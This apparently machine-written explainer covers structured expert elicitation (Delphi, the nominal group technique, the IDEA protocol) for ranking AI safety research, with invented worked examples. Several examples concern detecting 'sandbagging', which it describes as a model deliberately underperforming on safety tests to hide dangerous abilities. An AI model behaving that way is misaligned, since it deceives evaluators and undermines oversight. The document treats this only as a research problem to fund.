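# Structured expert elicitation methods for setting AI safety research priorities

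## What are experts being asked when they set research priorities?

Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to collect experts' judgements. The procedure sets whom the organisers ask, what panellists see of one another's answers, and how the organisers combine the answers into one. Ecologists, public-health researchers and intelligence analysts use it when a decision is needed before the data are available. According to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, it is "one of the only options" when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence, and it can also help prioritise a research agenda.

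AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, badly needs to rank its priorities. Donors gave the field around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 one foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. (Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.) Funding from other donors is growing too. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses from public information, puts the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy at $60 million for 2025 and an expected $350 million for 2026.

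Few people decide where AI safety research funding goes, and they work mostly without numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, they rely on a mix of rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a grantmaker there called the foundation's strategy for technical safety grants "currently underdeveloped".

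O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, name three things that hold the field back: too little money, too few skilled researchers, and uncertainty about which directions would reduce risk most for the effort. They asked 53 specialists about a list of 105 technical research areas, from the mathematics of training to the safekeeping of encryption keys. Funders ask experts because no dataset ranks these areas by the harm they will prevent, since most of that harm lies in the future.

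### The parts of a priority

"What should researchers work on first?" sounds like a single question. To answer it, an expert has to settle several others, often without noticing.

One question is which options exist. An area that nobody lists cannot be chosen, so whoever writes the list has some power over the result. O'Brien and colleagues based their list on a published review of problems with large language models, revised it after talking to about 15 experts, and left out governance research. The result also depends on how finely the organiser divides the options. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. For example, "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", although it is part of global health.

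Then come the size of the problem, the chance that research will solve it, and the difference that extra money makes. 80,000 Hours ties these together in a formula, which in simplified form reads:

> good done per extra dollar = good done by solving the whole problem × share of it that a doubling of effort would solve ÷ money already going in

The division is there because returns usually diminish. People take the best opportunities first, so a million dollars buys less in a crowded field than in an empty one.

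Surveys of AI researchers tend to combine all this into two ratings. *Importance* is how much solving a problem would reduce harm. *Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of money and time would buy, so it already takes crowding into account. O'Brien and colleagues measured importance by asking respondents, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that resolving an area's core challenges and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. They defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. For tractability, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The survey team then multiplied the two averages.

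Importance in this sense assumes that the research succeeds, so a field with no chance of success can still get the top score. The tractability question is based on two years and $10 million, which puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A funder with a billion dollars and a ten-year horizon would need to ask a different question.

Experts can also rank areas differently depending on the criterion. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to score areas of AI security for importance and, separately, for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance. The top three for cost-effectiveness were an open library of security guidance, specifications for high-end attack testing, and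 playbooks for responding to incidents. None of these three ranked in the top ten for importance, so a funder who had asked only about importance would have missed them.

The remaining question is how to weigh different kinds of harm, such as deaths against economic losses, or harm to people alive now against harm to people not yet born. 80,000 Hours offers a table for converting between such measures, but says the conversion rates depend heavily on worldview.

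### Which parts can anyone check?

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) explain in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that structured protocols cover only facts, which experts state as numbers and probabilities. A research priority consists only partly of such facts.

"Will researchers publish a working test for this fault by the end of 2028?" suits structured elicitation well because it is a forecast that will have an answer on a known date. *Resolution* is the point at which a forecasting question gets its answer and forecasts can be scored. Checkable forecasts can still be hard to make. 80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest of its factors to score because it requires anticipating the future, while the others mostly involve measuring the present.

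The effect of extra money is a matter of fact, but it is harder to check. It is the difference between what happens if the funder pays and what happens if it doesn't. Only one of these will happen, so we may never find out whether an expert was right.

How to weigh one harm against another is a value judgement, so later events can't settle it. Such judgements also enter questions that look factual. The severity threshold in O'Brien and colleagues' survey lists 100 deaths alongside $10 billion, which implies $100 million a life if read as an exchange rate. The researchers chose the figures to make the question concrete, and nothing suggests that they meant to price a life, but a respondent who valued a life at $10 million could not show that in the rating.

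The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, used in health research, separates the two kinds of judgement. Technical experts score each research idea on narrow questions. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* gives some of the wording, for example whether a study could be designed to answer the research question. Experts give 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.5 if they are informed but undecided. In a separate stage, a wider group, which may include patients, health workers and members of the public, ranks the criteria. If five criteria mattered equally, each would have an average rank of 3, so the organisers calculate each criterion's weight by dividing 3 by its actual average rank. An average rank of 2.47 gives a weight of 1.21, or 21% more than an equal share.

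Different groups weight the same criteria differently. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues, 2016) describes an early trial with three groups. Members of an international priority-setting network cared most about reducing the burden of disease, attendees at a child-health conference in Washington put deliverability first, and a South African group put equity first. These differences can still have little effect on the final list. Weighting the scores left the top 20 research options the same in a later exercise on child health in South Africa, and the top 15 the same in one on animal-borne disease in India. Of the 50 exercises that Yoshida and colleagues reviewed, 38 skipped the wider group, so most organisers never learn whether its weights would change their list.

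### One research area, with invented numbers

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend over two years and is considering research on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test and so hides a dangerous ability. Every figure below is made up.

| Part | Question for the panellist | Invented answer | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Does the area include abilities that testers simply overlooked? | No, only deliberate hiding | The organiser's choice |
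| Size of the problem | How likely is a disaster from a hidden ability within ten years, and how many people would die? | 5%; 2,000 deaths | Forecast, but slow to resolve |
| Size of the problem | What share of those deaths would a working detection method prevent? | 40% | Factual, hard to check |
| Chance of a solution | How likely is a working method in two years without the grant? | 20% | Forecast, checkable if the funder does not pay |
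| Extra money | How likely is it with the grant? | 30% | Forecast, checkable if the funder pays |
| Weighing harms | How much economic damage is as bad as one death? | Depends on the panellist | Value judgement |

A 5% chance of 2,000 deaths is 100 expected deaths. A working method would prevent 40 of them. The grant raises the chance of having that method by ten percentage points, so it prevents four expected deaths.

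A rival project at the same price would protect hospital software from AI-assisted attacks, preventing one expected death and $30 million of damage. The sandbagging project would prevent three more expected deaths but $30 million less damage. It is the better choice only for people who consider a death worse than $10 million of damage, which is a value judgment that better forecasting will not settle.

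But suppose one panellist thinks the grant would raise the chance of success only from 20% to 22%. The sandbagging project then prevents 0.8 expected deaths, and the hospital project is better at any exchange rate. This second disagreement is about facts. If the organiser had asked each panellist only for an overall score out of ten, the two disagreements would have looked identical.

### Combining and scoring the answers

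*Aggregation* is the rule for combining the panellists' separate numbers into one. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes mathematical aggregation, which uses a formula, from behavioural aggregation, in which the group members themselves work towards a shared figure. If three people give the sandbagging project chances of 10%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. A weighted average could fall almost anywhere between 10% and 90%, depending on how much the organiser trusts each person.

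One result is weak evidence of who was right, since something with a 22% chance happens fairly often. A record over many questions is better evidence, and the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

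Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports it expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they report 1 to sound decisive, their expected score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. The score is much less useful for rare disasters. When the disaster does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% both score almost zero, even though one is ten times the other.

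*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Hemming and colleagues apply the same idea to ranges, so an expert's 80% ranges should contain the true value 80% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful answers. If half of the events on a list occur, a person who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped the funder tell which events will occur.

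### What goes wrong in an ordinary meeting

The obvious alternative to structured elicitation is to have ten good experts discuss the question together. Groups catch errors that individuals miss (Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues, 2022, *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*), but members also defer to whoever has high status or talks the most.

How much someone talks in a group is a poor sign of how much they know. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports on research led by the psychologist Cameron Anderson, in which students worked in groups and then judged one another. They took the most talkative members for the smartest, even when those members had offered more wrong answers to maths problems. The leaders scored no better on average than anyone else on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Anderson said dominant people took charge mainly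 because they "jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said". A panel of specialists may be harder to impress than students doing set exercises, but research priorities don't have right answers that the panel can check on the spot, as maths problems do.

When the answer is a number, speaking first also biases other people's estimates. People *anchor*: they start from the figure they have just heard and adjust too little, even if it is irrelevant. If the chair opens by putting the sandbagging project at 30%, the group is likely to argue about 25% and 35%. Because of this risk, Hemming and colleagues left past data out of their questionnaire about future events on the Great Barrier Reef unless participants needed it to understand a question.

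A one-off survey stops outspoken panellists and the chair's opening view from swaying the others, but it doesn't fix vague questions. Experts on the reef had mostly recorded their judgements in official assessments as "Very Good", "Good", "Poor" or "Very Poor", and two people can both write "Poor" but mean quite different conditions. "Significantly reduce the risk" is vague in the same way, since one respondent may take it to mean by a tenth and another by half. In a single round, nobody discovers the misunderstanding, and a panellist who knows a decisive fact can't share it.

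An organiser therefore wants the exchange of information without the deference, and each of the main methods goes about this by controlling something different.

In the Delphi method, panellists answer repeated rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Before each new round, the organiser shows them a summary of the previous round's answers and reasons, which is called controlled feedback. Anonymity is the main control, because panellists cannot tell whether a famous professor or a doctoral student wrote an argument.

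The nominal group technique is a structured meeting in which a moderator has people write down their ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them, and then rank them privately.

In a prediction poll, people give probabilities for events that the organisers will later check, and a statistical rule combines the forecasts. Each forecaster is scored and builds up a record of accuracy, which they cannot improve by sounding confident.

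Structured adversarial collaboration brings together people who already disagree. A moderator helps them agree in advance on tests or questions that would distinguish between their views. They look especially for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute.

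## How does a Delphi study work?

The Delphi method came out of Cold War planning. In the early 1950s the US Air Force paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study the use of expert opinion. RAND used the method to estimate which American industrial targets a Soviet planner would choose and how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. According to *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), the alternative was costly data collection and a model almost too big for the computers of the day. The model's results would have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy anyway, so RAND asked experts for their guesses directly.

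A 1964 study by T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer made the method known outside defence. Their panellists suggested future developments in fields such as automation and weapons, then estimated the year by which each had an even chance of happening. Helmer had already defended the use of experts in a paper with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) recounts their argument that fields without exact laws have to draw on experts' background knowledge, most of which the experts have never put into words.

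### From panel to report

An organiser first defines the problem, which determines who counts as knowledgeable about it. RAND's researchers suggested judging expertise by standing among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information, or people's ratings of their own knowledge. Many invitees will not answer or will leave between rounds. In a Canadian study of home communication services, the people who dropped out had been more critical of the study than those who stayed. A panel can therefore move towards agreement partly because its critics have left.

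The first round usually asks open questions. For a research agenda, the organiser might ask each panellist to name the five problems that most need work, then merge duplicates and turn the answers into statements that everyone can rate. This gives panellists some say over what goes on the list, but the organiser still influences it, because merging two proposals removes the difference between them. Some organisers save time by skipping the open round and sending out a finished list. But Linstone and Turoff write that a common cause of failure is organisers imposing their own view of a problem and leaving no room for others.

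Panellists then rate every item privately. The organiser calculates each item's median and *interquartile range* (the span covering the middle half of the answers) and sends these figures back to the panel as controlled feedback. In the classic procedure, panellists whose answers fall outside that range must also give written reasons, which the organiser circulates without names. Because people near the median don't have to defend their answers, an organiser who wants the best arguments on both sides should ask everyone for reasons.

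Panellists now rate the items again and can change their answers. OBrien describes repeating the cycle until another round no longer changes the answers significantly. Many studies stop sooner. The forecaster Joseph Martino advised in 1972 that going beyond two rounds often had no advantage, and panellists have limited patience.

The final report gives the group's answer to each item and, if the organiser is careful, any remaining disagreement. Delphi's developers at RAND never required unanimity. They expected that opinions might still differ significantly at the end, and they used a statistical summary partly so that every panellist's answer would count towards the result.

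### One item through two rounds

Suppose eleven panellists rate this statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree): "Methods for detecting sandbagging should be among the first areas funded over the next two years." The ratings in this example are invented.

| Panellist | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
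| Round 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

In round 1, the median rating is 6 and the middle half of the ratings runs from 4 to 8. The organiser sends the panel these figures with a few of the reasons panellists gave for their ratings. Panellist K writes that every other safety test depends on models not hiding their abilities. Panellist A writes that researchers can check a detection method only on models they have trained to sandbag, which may behave differently from a model that sandbags unprompted.

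Five people then change their ratings. The median rises to 7, and the middle half of the ratings narrows to between 6 and 8. Whether the item has "reached consensus" depends on the study's rule for consensus.

| Consensus rule | Round 2 result | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| The middle half spans no more than 2 points | 6 to 8 | Yes |
| More than half the panel rates the item 7 or higher | 7 of 11 (64%) | Yes |
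| At least 70% rate it 7 or higher | 64% | No |
| At least 60% rate it 7 or higher, and at most 15% rate it 3 or lower | 64% and 18% | No |

If panellist C had gone up one more point, to 7, the share of high ratings would have been 73% and the item would have passed the 70% rule. None of these thresholds is the correct one, so an organiser who picks the rule after seeing the ratings can decide whether the item makes the final list. To prevent this, the organiser should fix and publish the rule before round 1.

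The first rule also hides dissent. A and B could both have answered 1, and the middle half would still run from 6 to 8. But A's objection may be the panel's most useful contribution. If it is correct, the research is worth much less than the median suggests. A funder should get the full spread of ratings and A's reason along with the median.

### Stability, agreement and truth

A stopping rule based on change measures *stability*, meaning that people give the same answers as in the last round, even if those answers are far apart. If five panellists rate an item 2, six rate it 8, and nobody moves in the next round, the answers are stable but the panel is split. The median is 8, which looks like strong support. Panels may split by profession. In a French study of medical forecasts that included the artificial heart, Derian and Morize found clusters of like-minded experts and advised decision-makers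 to look at how researchers, clinicians and surgeons differed.

A Delphi panel can agree on a wrong answer even after several rounds of feedback. Helmer ran a Delphi study on the 1952 US presidential election with seven panellists, who after four rounds converged on Adlai Stevenson, but Dwight Eisenhower won. One election is little evidence of how accurate the method is. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a longer check, in which researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

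The panel's judgement on the sandbagging statement can never be checked against an outcome, as an election forecast can, because the statement is partly a value judgement. Another round might bring the panelists closer to agreement, but it couldn't show that they were right.

### Variants for research agendas

A conventional Delphi study can last several months, and in AI the options may change before the panel finishes. *Real-time Delphi* replaces the rounds with a website. A panellist answers a question, immediately sees the group's median, spread and reasons, and can revise the answer until the organiser closes the study. Linstone and Turoff described an early computer version in 1975 and noted that the organiser has to settle the structure of the exchange beforehand, whereas a team working on paper can adapt the next questionnaire to the last set of answers. Early participants may also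 have too much influence, because their ratings are the first "group view" that later ones see. Looking back at the method in *Delphi*, Linstone and Turoff (2011) expected the internet to widen participation in planning.

In a *policy Delphi*, which Turoff developed, the organiser tries to bring out the strongest opposing positions on a question and the reasons for them, so lasting disagreement does not mean the study has failed. Panellists often rate each option on separate scales, such as desirability and feasibility. For a research agenda, this shows whether panellists reject an area because they think it cannot work or because they don't want it. A funder could address the first objection with a small pilot study, but not the second. The method can also handle large groups. A five-round policy Delphi on digital development in Latin America and the Caribbean drew 1,454 contributions.

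Both variants keep panellists from talking to each other directly, but the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets them talk. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The organiser recruits a diverse group, and each person looks into the question alone and gives a private first estimate. The organiser then shows the group everyone's estimates, and a facilitator leads a discussion. Afterwards, each person makes a second private estimate, and a formula combines these second estimates.

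For example, four people might privately answer the question "Will researchers publish a working test for sandbagging by the end of 2028?" with 10%, 20%, 35% and 60%, an average of about 31%. They then discover in discussion that the person at 60% counted any test that works on one model, while the others had in mind a test that works on most. They agree on the stricter meaning and answer again, without having to settle on a common figure. Their new answers are 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, an average of 22.5%. The discussion cleared up a misunderstanding that they might not have noticed from a median and a few written comments.

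Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used the protocol to forecast geopolitical events. The Great Barrier Reef study by Hemming and colleagues showed that it can also work remotely. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and asked them to make judgements about 14 future events. Cost was one reason for the remote design, since conservation projects can rarely pay for face-to-face sessions or a trained facilitator (Methods Blog, *Who to Trust?*, 2018). The protocol does bring back some of the problems of meetings, because participants write their second estimates in private but have already heard what the most prominent experts in their group think.

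### Sackman's attack and the replies

The harshest assessment of Delphi came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) looked at about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically sound.

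Sackman also argued that Delphi questions can be ambiguous. For example, the answer to "When will mass information utilities become commonplace?" could be the sixteenth century for someone who thinks of printed books, the 1950s for someone who thinks of television, or a date after 2000 for someone who thinks of two-way computer services in every home. He compared such questions to inkblots, on which people project whatever they have in mind. Panellists also answer quickly. When Sackman served on a panel for a Bell Canada study, he took 65 minutes to complete a 207-item questionnaire, or about 19 seconds an item. A panel that rated all 105 research areas in the survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues for both importance and tractability would face about as many questions, 210.

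He also objected that organisers often chose experts from among their acquaintances and didn't explain their choices. His most alarming example, from an article in *The New Yorker*, was a Delphi study meant to help set the US safety limit for asbestos. Every member of its health panel except Dr Selikoff had been a paid consultant for the asbestos industry or had received research money from it. Selikoff asked why anyone would guess at the effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

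Sackman doubted that expertise helped much. In the Canadian study of home communications, a panel of 25 housewives gave much the same forecasts as 26 experts. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study compared the forecasts with each other and not with what later happened, so both groups may have known a lot or neither may have.

His most serious charge was that Delphi produces "specious consensus". Once panellists have seen the median, he argued, they know which answer the organiser will treat as correct, and they drift towards it. RAND's own Norman Dalkey had found that showing people the median alone produced as much convergence as showing them the median with reasons. Sackman also cited a 1938 experiment in which the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party. The true figure was about 35,000. Without any information,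 the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. After McGregor gave the same people figures five times too high, the range narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000, close to the false figures.

McGregor's participants received false figures from the experimenter, whereas Delphi panellists see one another's honest answers, and a panellist who knows little about an item may be right to move towards those who know more. The experiment shows that a narrowing spread is no evidence of accuracy, but not that Delphi medians mislead people. Sackman himself admitted that it was "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he had not systematically compared Delphi with rival forecasting methods.

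Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to replies. But OBrien records that Helmer also accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that collecting expert judgement needed much more research. Linstone and Turoff, responding to Delphi's critics in general, argued that choosing good members is a problem for every committee and that critics often condemned the whole method because one design had failed. But they accepted an important part of the complaint, writing that when organisers ignore disagreement, discouraged dissenters drop out and the result is an artificial consensus.

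Their point about committees is fair, though a committee's members are usually known, and readers can ask who pays them. The point about failed designs is harder to accept, because if every failure is put down to bad execution, no result could count against Delphi.

### What better practice can fix

Organisers can address many of the problems Sackman listed. They can test questions on a few people first and define words such as "working" or "severe". They can keep questionnaires short (Martino suggested at most 25 items) and pay panellists for their time, as Linstone and Turoff recommend. They can keep individual answers secret and still publish the panellists' names, how they were chosen, their financial interests and how many dropped out. They can also print the first-round ratings next to the final ones, so that readers see how much the ratings changed.

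After the first round, panellists' answers are no longer independent because they partly reflect one another. Eleven similar ratings are then weaker evidence than eleven from people who had never seen the group's view. Any method that uses feedback has this problem, including IDEA. The most the organiser can do is keep the first-round answers and show panellists good reasons as well as a number.

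Evidence on when the method works also came slowly. OBrien concluded in 1978 that Delphi's validity had still not been established after 25 years of use. Two decades later, when Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the technique, the *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* noted that few studies had tested its validity, and that those studies often didn't report the conditions readers would need to know to interpret them.

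## How does the nominal group technique produce a ranked list?

Unlike Delphi, in which panellists never meet, the nominal group technique puts people in one room but restricts when they may talk. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed it at the University of Wisconsin in 1968, after studying how community programmes could involve citizens in planning. It is called "nominal" because participants are a group in name only during the parts of the meeting when they work side by side without speaking.

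*An Empirical Test of the Nominal Group Technique* (Stephenson, 1978) quotes Van de Ven's description of the technique, in which seven to ten people sit around a table. The moderator asks a specific question, such as "Which problems in testing AI models most need research in the next two years?" Everyone then writes down answers in silence for ten to twenty minutes. Writing alone means that each person can start from a different idea. In an ordinary meeting, the first suggestion tends to set the subject, and Van de Ven observed that groups then "fall into a rut", following one train of thought for long periods.

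The moderator then asks each person in turn to read out one idea, which a recorder writes on a flip chart. This continues without discussion until nobody has anything to add, so a senior or talkative panellist can't fill the chart before the others have spoken. An experiment that Chung and Ferris published in 1971 illustrates the problem. Twelve graduate students analysed two cases in writing and then discussed them. Two of the six who talked least were among the strongest students, but the group didn't use their ideas, and its decision was worse than what some members had written on their own.

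Next the group works through the chart item by item, clarifying each idea and arguing about its merits. As in the IDEA protocol, talking can clear up misunderstandings. Going in order stops the first few ideas from using up the time. This step is the most like an ordinary meeting, so participants again feel pressure to agree with important people.

Each person then ranks the ideas privately, often choosing only a handful, so a junior researcher can rank a professor's favourite last without saying so in front of the group. The moderator adds up the rankings by a rule fixed beforehand, which prevents the chair from declaring a consensus that many participants don't share.

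### Why people write before they talk

In 18 of the 22 experiments listed in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987), people working alone produced more ideas in total than the same number of people talking in a group, with duplicates counted once. The other four experiments, all with groups of two, found no difference. These results contradict the 1957 claim by Osborn, the best-known advocate of brainstorming, that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists call the pooled individuals "nominal groups" although they never meet, so the results support only the silent writing step of the nominal group technique.

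In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, 48 German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the boys expected to be assessed individually, four working alone produced a total of 84 different ideas, while four talking together produced 32. When they expected the researchers to assess only the pooled result, the totals were 65 and 24. The average idea was about equally good in all conditions, so the boys working alone also had more good ideas.

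In a later experiment to find the cause, each psychology student in a group of four sat in a separate room, where lights showed when another member of the group was speaking.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |
| Lights on, but free to ignore them | 103 |
| Talking around a table | 56 |
| Had to wait for silence, could not hear the others | 46 |
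| Had to wait for silence, could hear the others | 38 |

Having to wait halved the number of ideas, even for students who couldn't hear anyone else's. They weren't short of time either, since talk filled only 73% of the sessions around a table. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that having to wait before voicing an idea interferes with thinking of more. Diehl and Stroebe had only three groups of four in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large and fits the earlier experiments.

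Delbecq and Van de Ven also expected people to build on each other's ideas as they heard them read out, but the evidence for that is weaker. In a 1969 experiment with 128 students, Rotter and Portugal found that those who worked alone throughout produced more solutions than those who spent half the session in a group. An organiser who only wants a long list of research topics could collect it by email, so the main reason to hold a meeting is the discussion and ranking.

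### The 1974 comparison with Delphi and ordinary meetings

Van de Ven tested the whole technique at a large university in the American Midwest that employed about 250 dormitory counsellors but had no clear description of their job. He formed 60 groups of seven people, mixing students, counsellors and staff, and asked each group to list what a counsellor should do. Twenty groups used the nominal group technique, twenty held an ordinary discussion, and twenty answered two rounds of Delphi questionnaires.

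The nominal groups produced significantly more ideas than the ordinary ones, and about as many as the Delphi groups. Participants also rated their satisfaction on five questions, such as whether they had felt free to contribute and whether their time had been well spent. The nominal groups were significantly more satisfied than either of the others. Delphi participants were slightly more satisfied than people in ordinary meetings, but the difference wasn't significant. Stephenson also gives the costs, in 1970s dollars:

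| | Ordinary meeting | Nominal group | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per group | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Cost per group | $11.00 | $11.50 | $22.00 |
| Hours per participant | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Calendar time for all groups | Four evenings | Four evenings | Five months |

This is a strong result for an organiser choosing between an ordinary meeting and a nominal group, because the extra structure added fifty cents and a quarter of an hour per person. It is less informative about priorities. Van de Ven was testing a method he had helped to invent, and because his question had no known answer, he could count ideas but not check whether a group had ranked the right ones first. Participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute for that check. *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques in Groups of Different Sizes* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978) gave students estimation problems and found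 that the nominal groups were the least accurate but the most satisfied with their method.

Nominal groups don't always list more ideas than ordinary groups, either. In 1975 Green asked 70 students, in groups of five, what problems they had noticed in their data-processing course, and both kinds of group listed about the same number. The discussion step comes after the ideas are on the chart, so Green's omission of it, which Stephenson criticizes, is very unlikely to explain the result. Green's explanation is more plausible, that the students were volunteers who knew the problems well and were willing to talk about them. A panel of specialists who already know one another's favourite topics may gain as little from the technique.

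### How the tally can change the winner

Suppose five panellists rank research topics A, B and C, with 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third.

| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three panellists rank A, B, C | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Two panellists rank B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 7 |

A has more first places, and three of the five panellists prefer it to B, but B wins by 12 points to 11 because nobody ranks it last. Averaging the ranks would give the same order. A funder who wants the majority's favourite should choose A, and one who wants a topic that no panellist ranks last should choose B, but the ballots don't show which of these a funder ought to want.

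The result also depends on C, even though C has no chance of winning. If the organiser had left C off the list and everyone had kept the same preferences, A would have won by 8 to 7, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. An organiser can therefore change which of the strong topics comes first by adding a weak topic or merging two topics into one. The points scale can change the winner too. With all three topics on the list and 5, 2 and 1 points for the three places, A beats B by 17 to 16.

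Panellists can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the two who put B first actually thought A was the second-best topic. If they had ranked it second, A would have won by 13 to 12. Because they ranked it last, B won, and since the ballots are private, nobody could tell what they had done.

A published ranking therefore depends on the list and the formula as well as on opinions. As with a Delphi consensus rule, the organiser should announce the formula in advance, and should also publish the ballots without names so that readers can try other formulas. If two topics change places under another reasonable formula, a funder shouldn't give much weight to which one came first. A topic that stays near the top under all reasonable formulas is a safer choice.

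### The James Lind Alliance's top tens

Health research has used an adapted form of the technique on a large scale, because researchers do not always study what patients and doctors want to know. *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* cites a 2000 comparison on knee arthritis, which found that patients, physiotherapists and doctors had little enthusiasm for drug trials, although these made up the vast majority of published treatment studies.

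The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in *priority-setting partnerships*. Each partnership agrees on a top ten of unanswered research questions, usually for one condition or area of care. The Alliance has facilitated more than two hundred partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*.

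The James Lind Alliance (2021) sets out the procedure in a guidebook. A steering group defines the scope and surveys people on which questions they want answered. The partnership's team removes submissions that are out of scope, combines similar ones, and checks the existing evidence to make sure that each question is unanswered. An interim vote cuts the list to a shortlist, and 12 to 30 people rank the shortlist at a one-day workshop.

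Participants first rank the whole shortlist at home. At the workshop they split into small groups, usually three, each with a balance of patients, carers and clinicians and a facilitator from the Alliance. Each person names the questions they consider most and least important, and the group then arranges cards, one per question, in an agreed order. The organisers add up each question's ranks across the groups, and the question with the lowest total comes first. In the afternoon, new groups start from that combined order and rank again. The organisers add up the new ranks, and all the participants discuss the result and settle the top ten, voting if they can't agree. The University of York describes a workshop on medically unexplained symptoms where four groups ranked 17 questions this way.

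The Alliance departs from Delbecq and Van de Ven's design mainly by having people make the deciding rankings aloud, in a group, so a patient who disagrees with a consultant has to say so. It tries to reduce the difference in status by leaving titles off name badges, having facilitators make sure that patients and carers get to speak, and requiring clinicians to declare any research interests. Funders and researchers may watch, but only silently from the edge of the room. Adding up group rankings also loses information, since a question that all ten people in a group wanted first counts the same as one they put first as a compromise.

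It is much less clear whether anyone then pays for the research. The British government's health research institute funds the Alliance's staff but not normally the partnerships, which raise their own money and have to interest funders in their results. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, noted that few studies had examined how partnerships plan for this stage or what affects the fate of their priorities. They interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships, including 13 people who had led one. Such interviews can trace how a question reached a funder. But the interviewees were chosen for variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all the questions received money, or how many of the funded studies would have gone ahead without a list.

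### What the meeting costs

The nominal group technique has everyone speak in turn, so it doesn't work with a hundred people. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* gives the usual size as 9 to 12 experts, and even that may be too many. Boje and Murnighan's students felt less free to contribute in groups of eleven than in groups of seven. Larger exercises have to run several groups and merge their lists. In 1975 a task force of 156 residents in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, named 428 local problems at its first meeting. City staff reorganised these into 78 before the residents chose 13 priorities, so much of the selection was left to the staff. The Alliance also warns that participants propose merging questions to fit more into the top ten, which can make the questions too broad to guide research.

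Everyone must also be free at the same time. The Alliance advises inviting people at least eight weeks ahead. A standard workshop needs three facilitators, three rooms and money for travel. The Alliance has also run workshops online, where participants don't have to travel but must still set aside a day.

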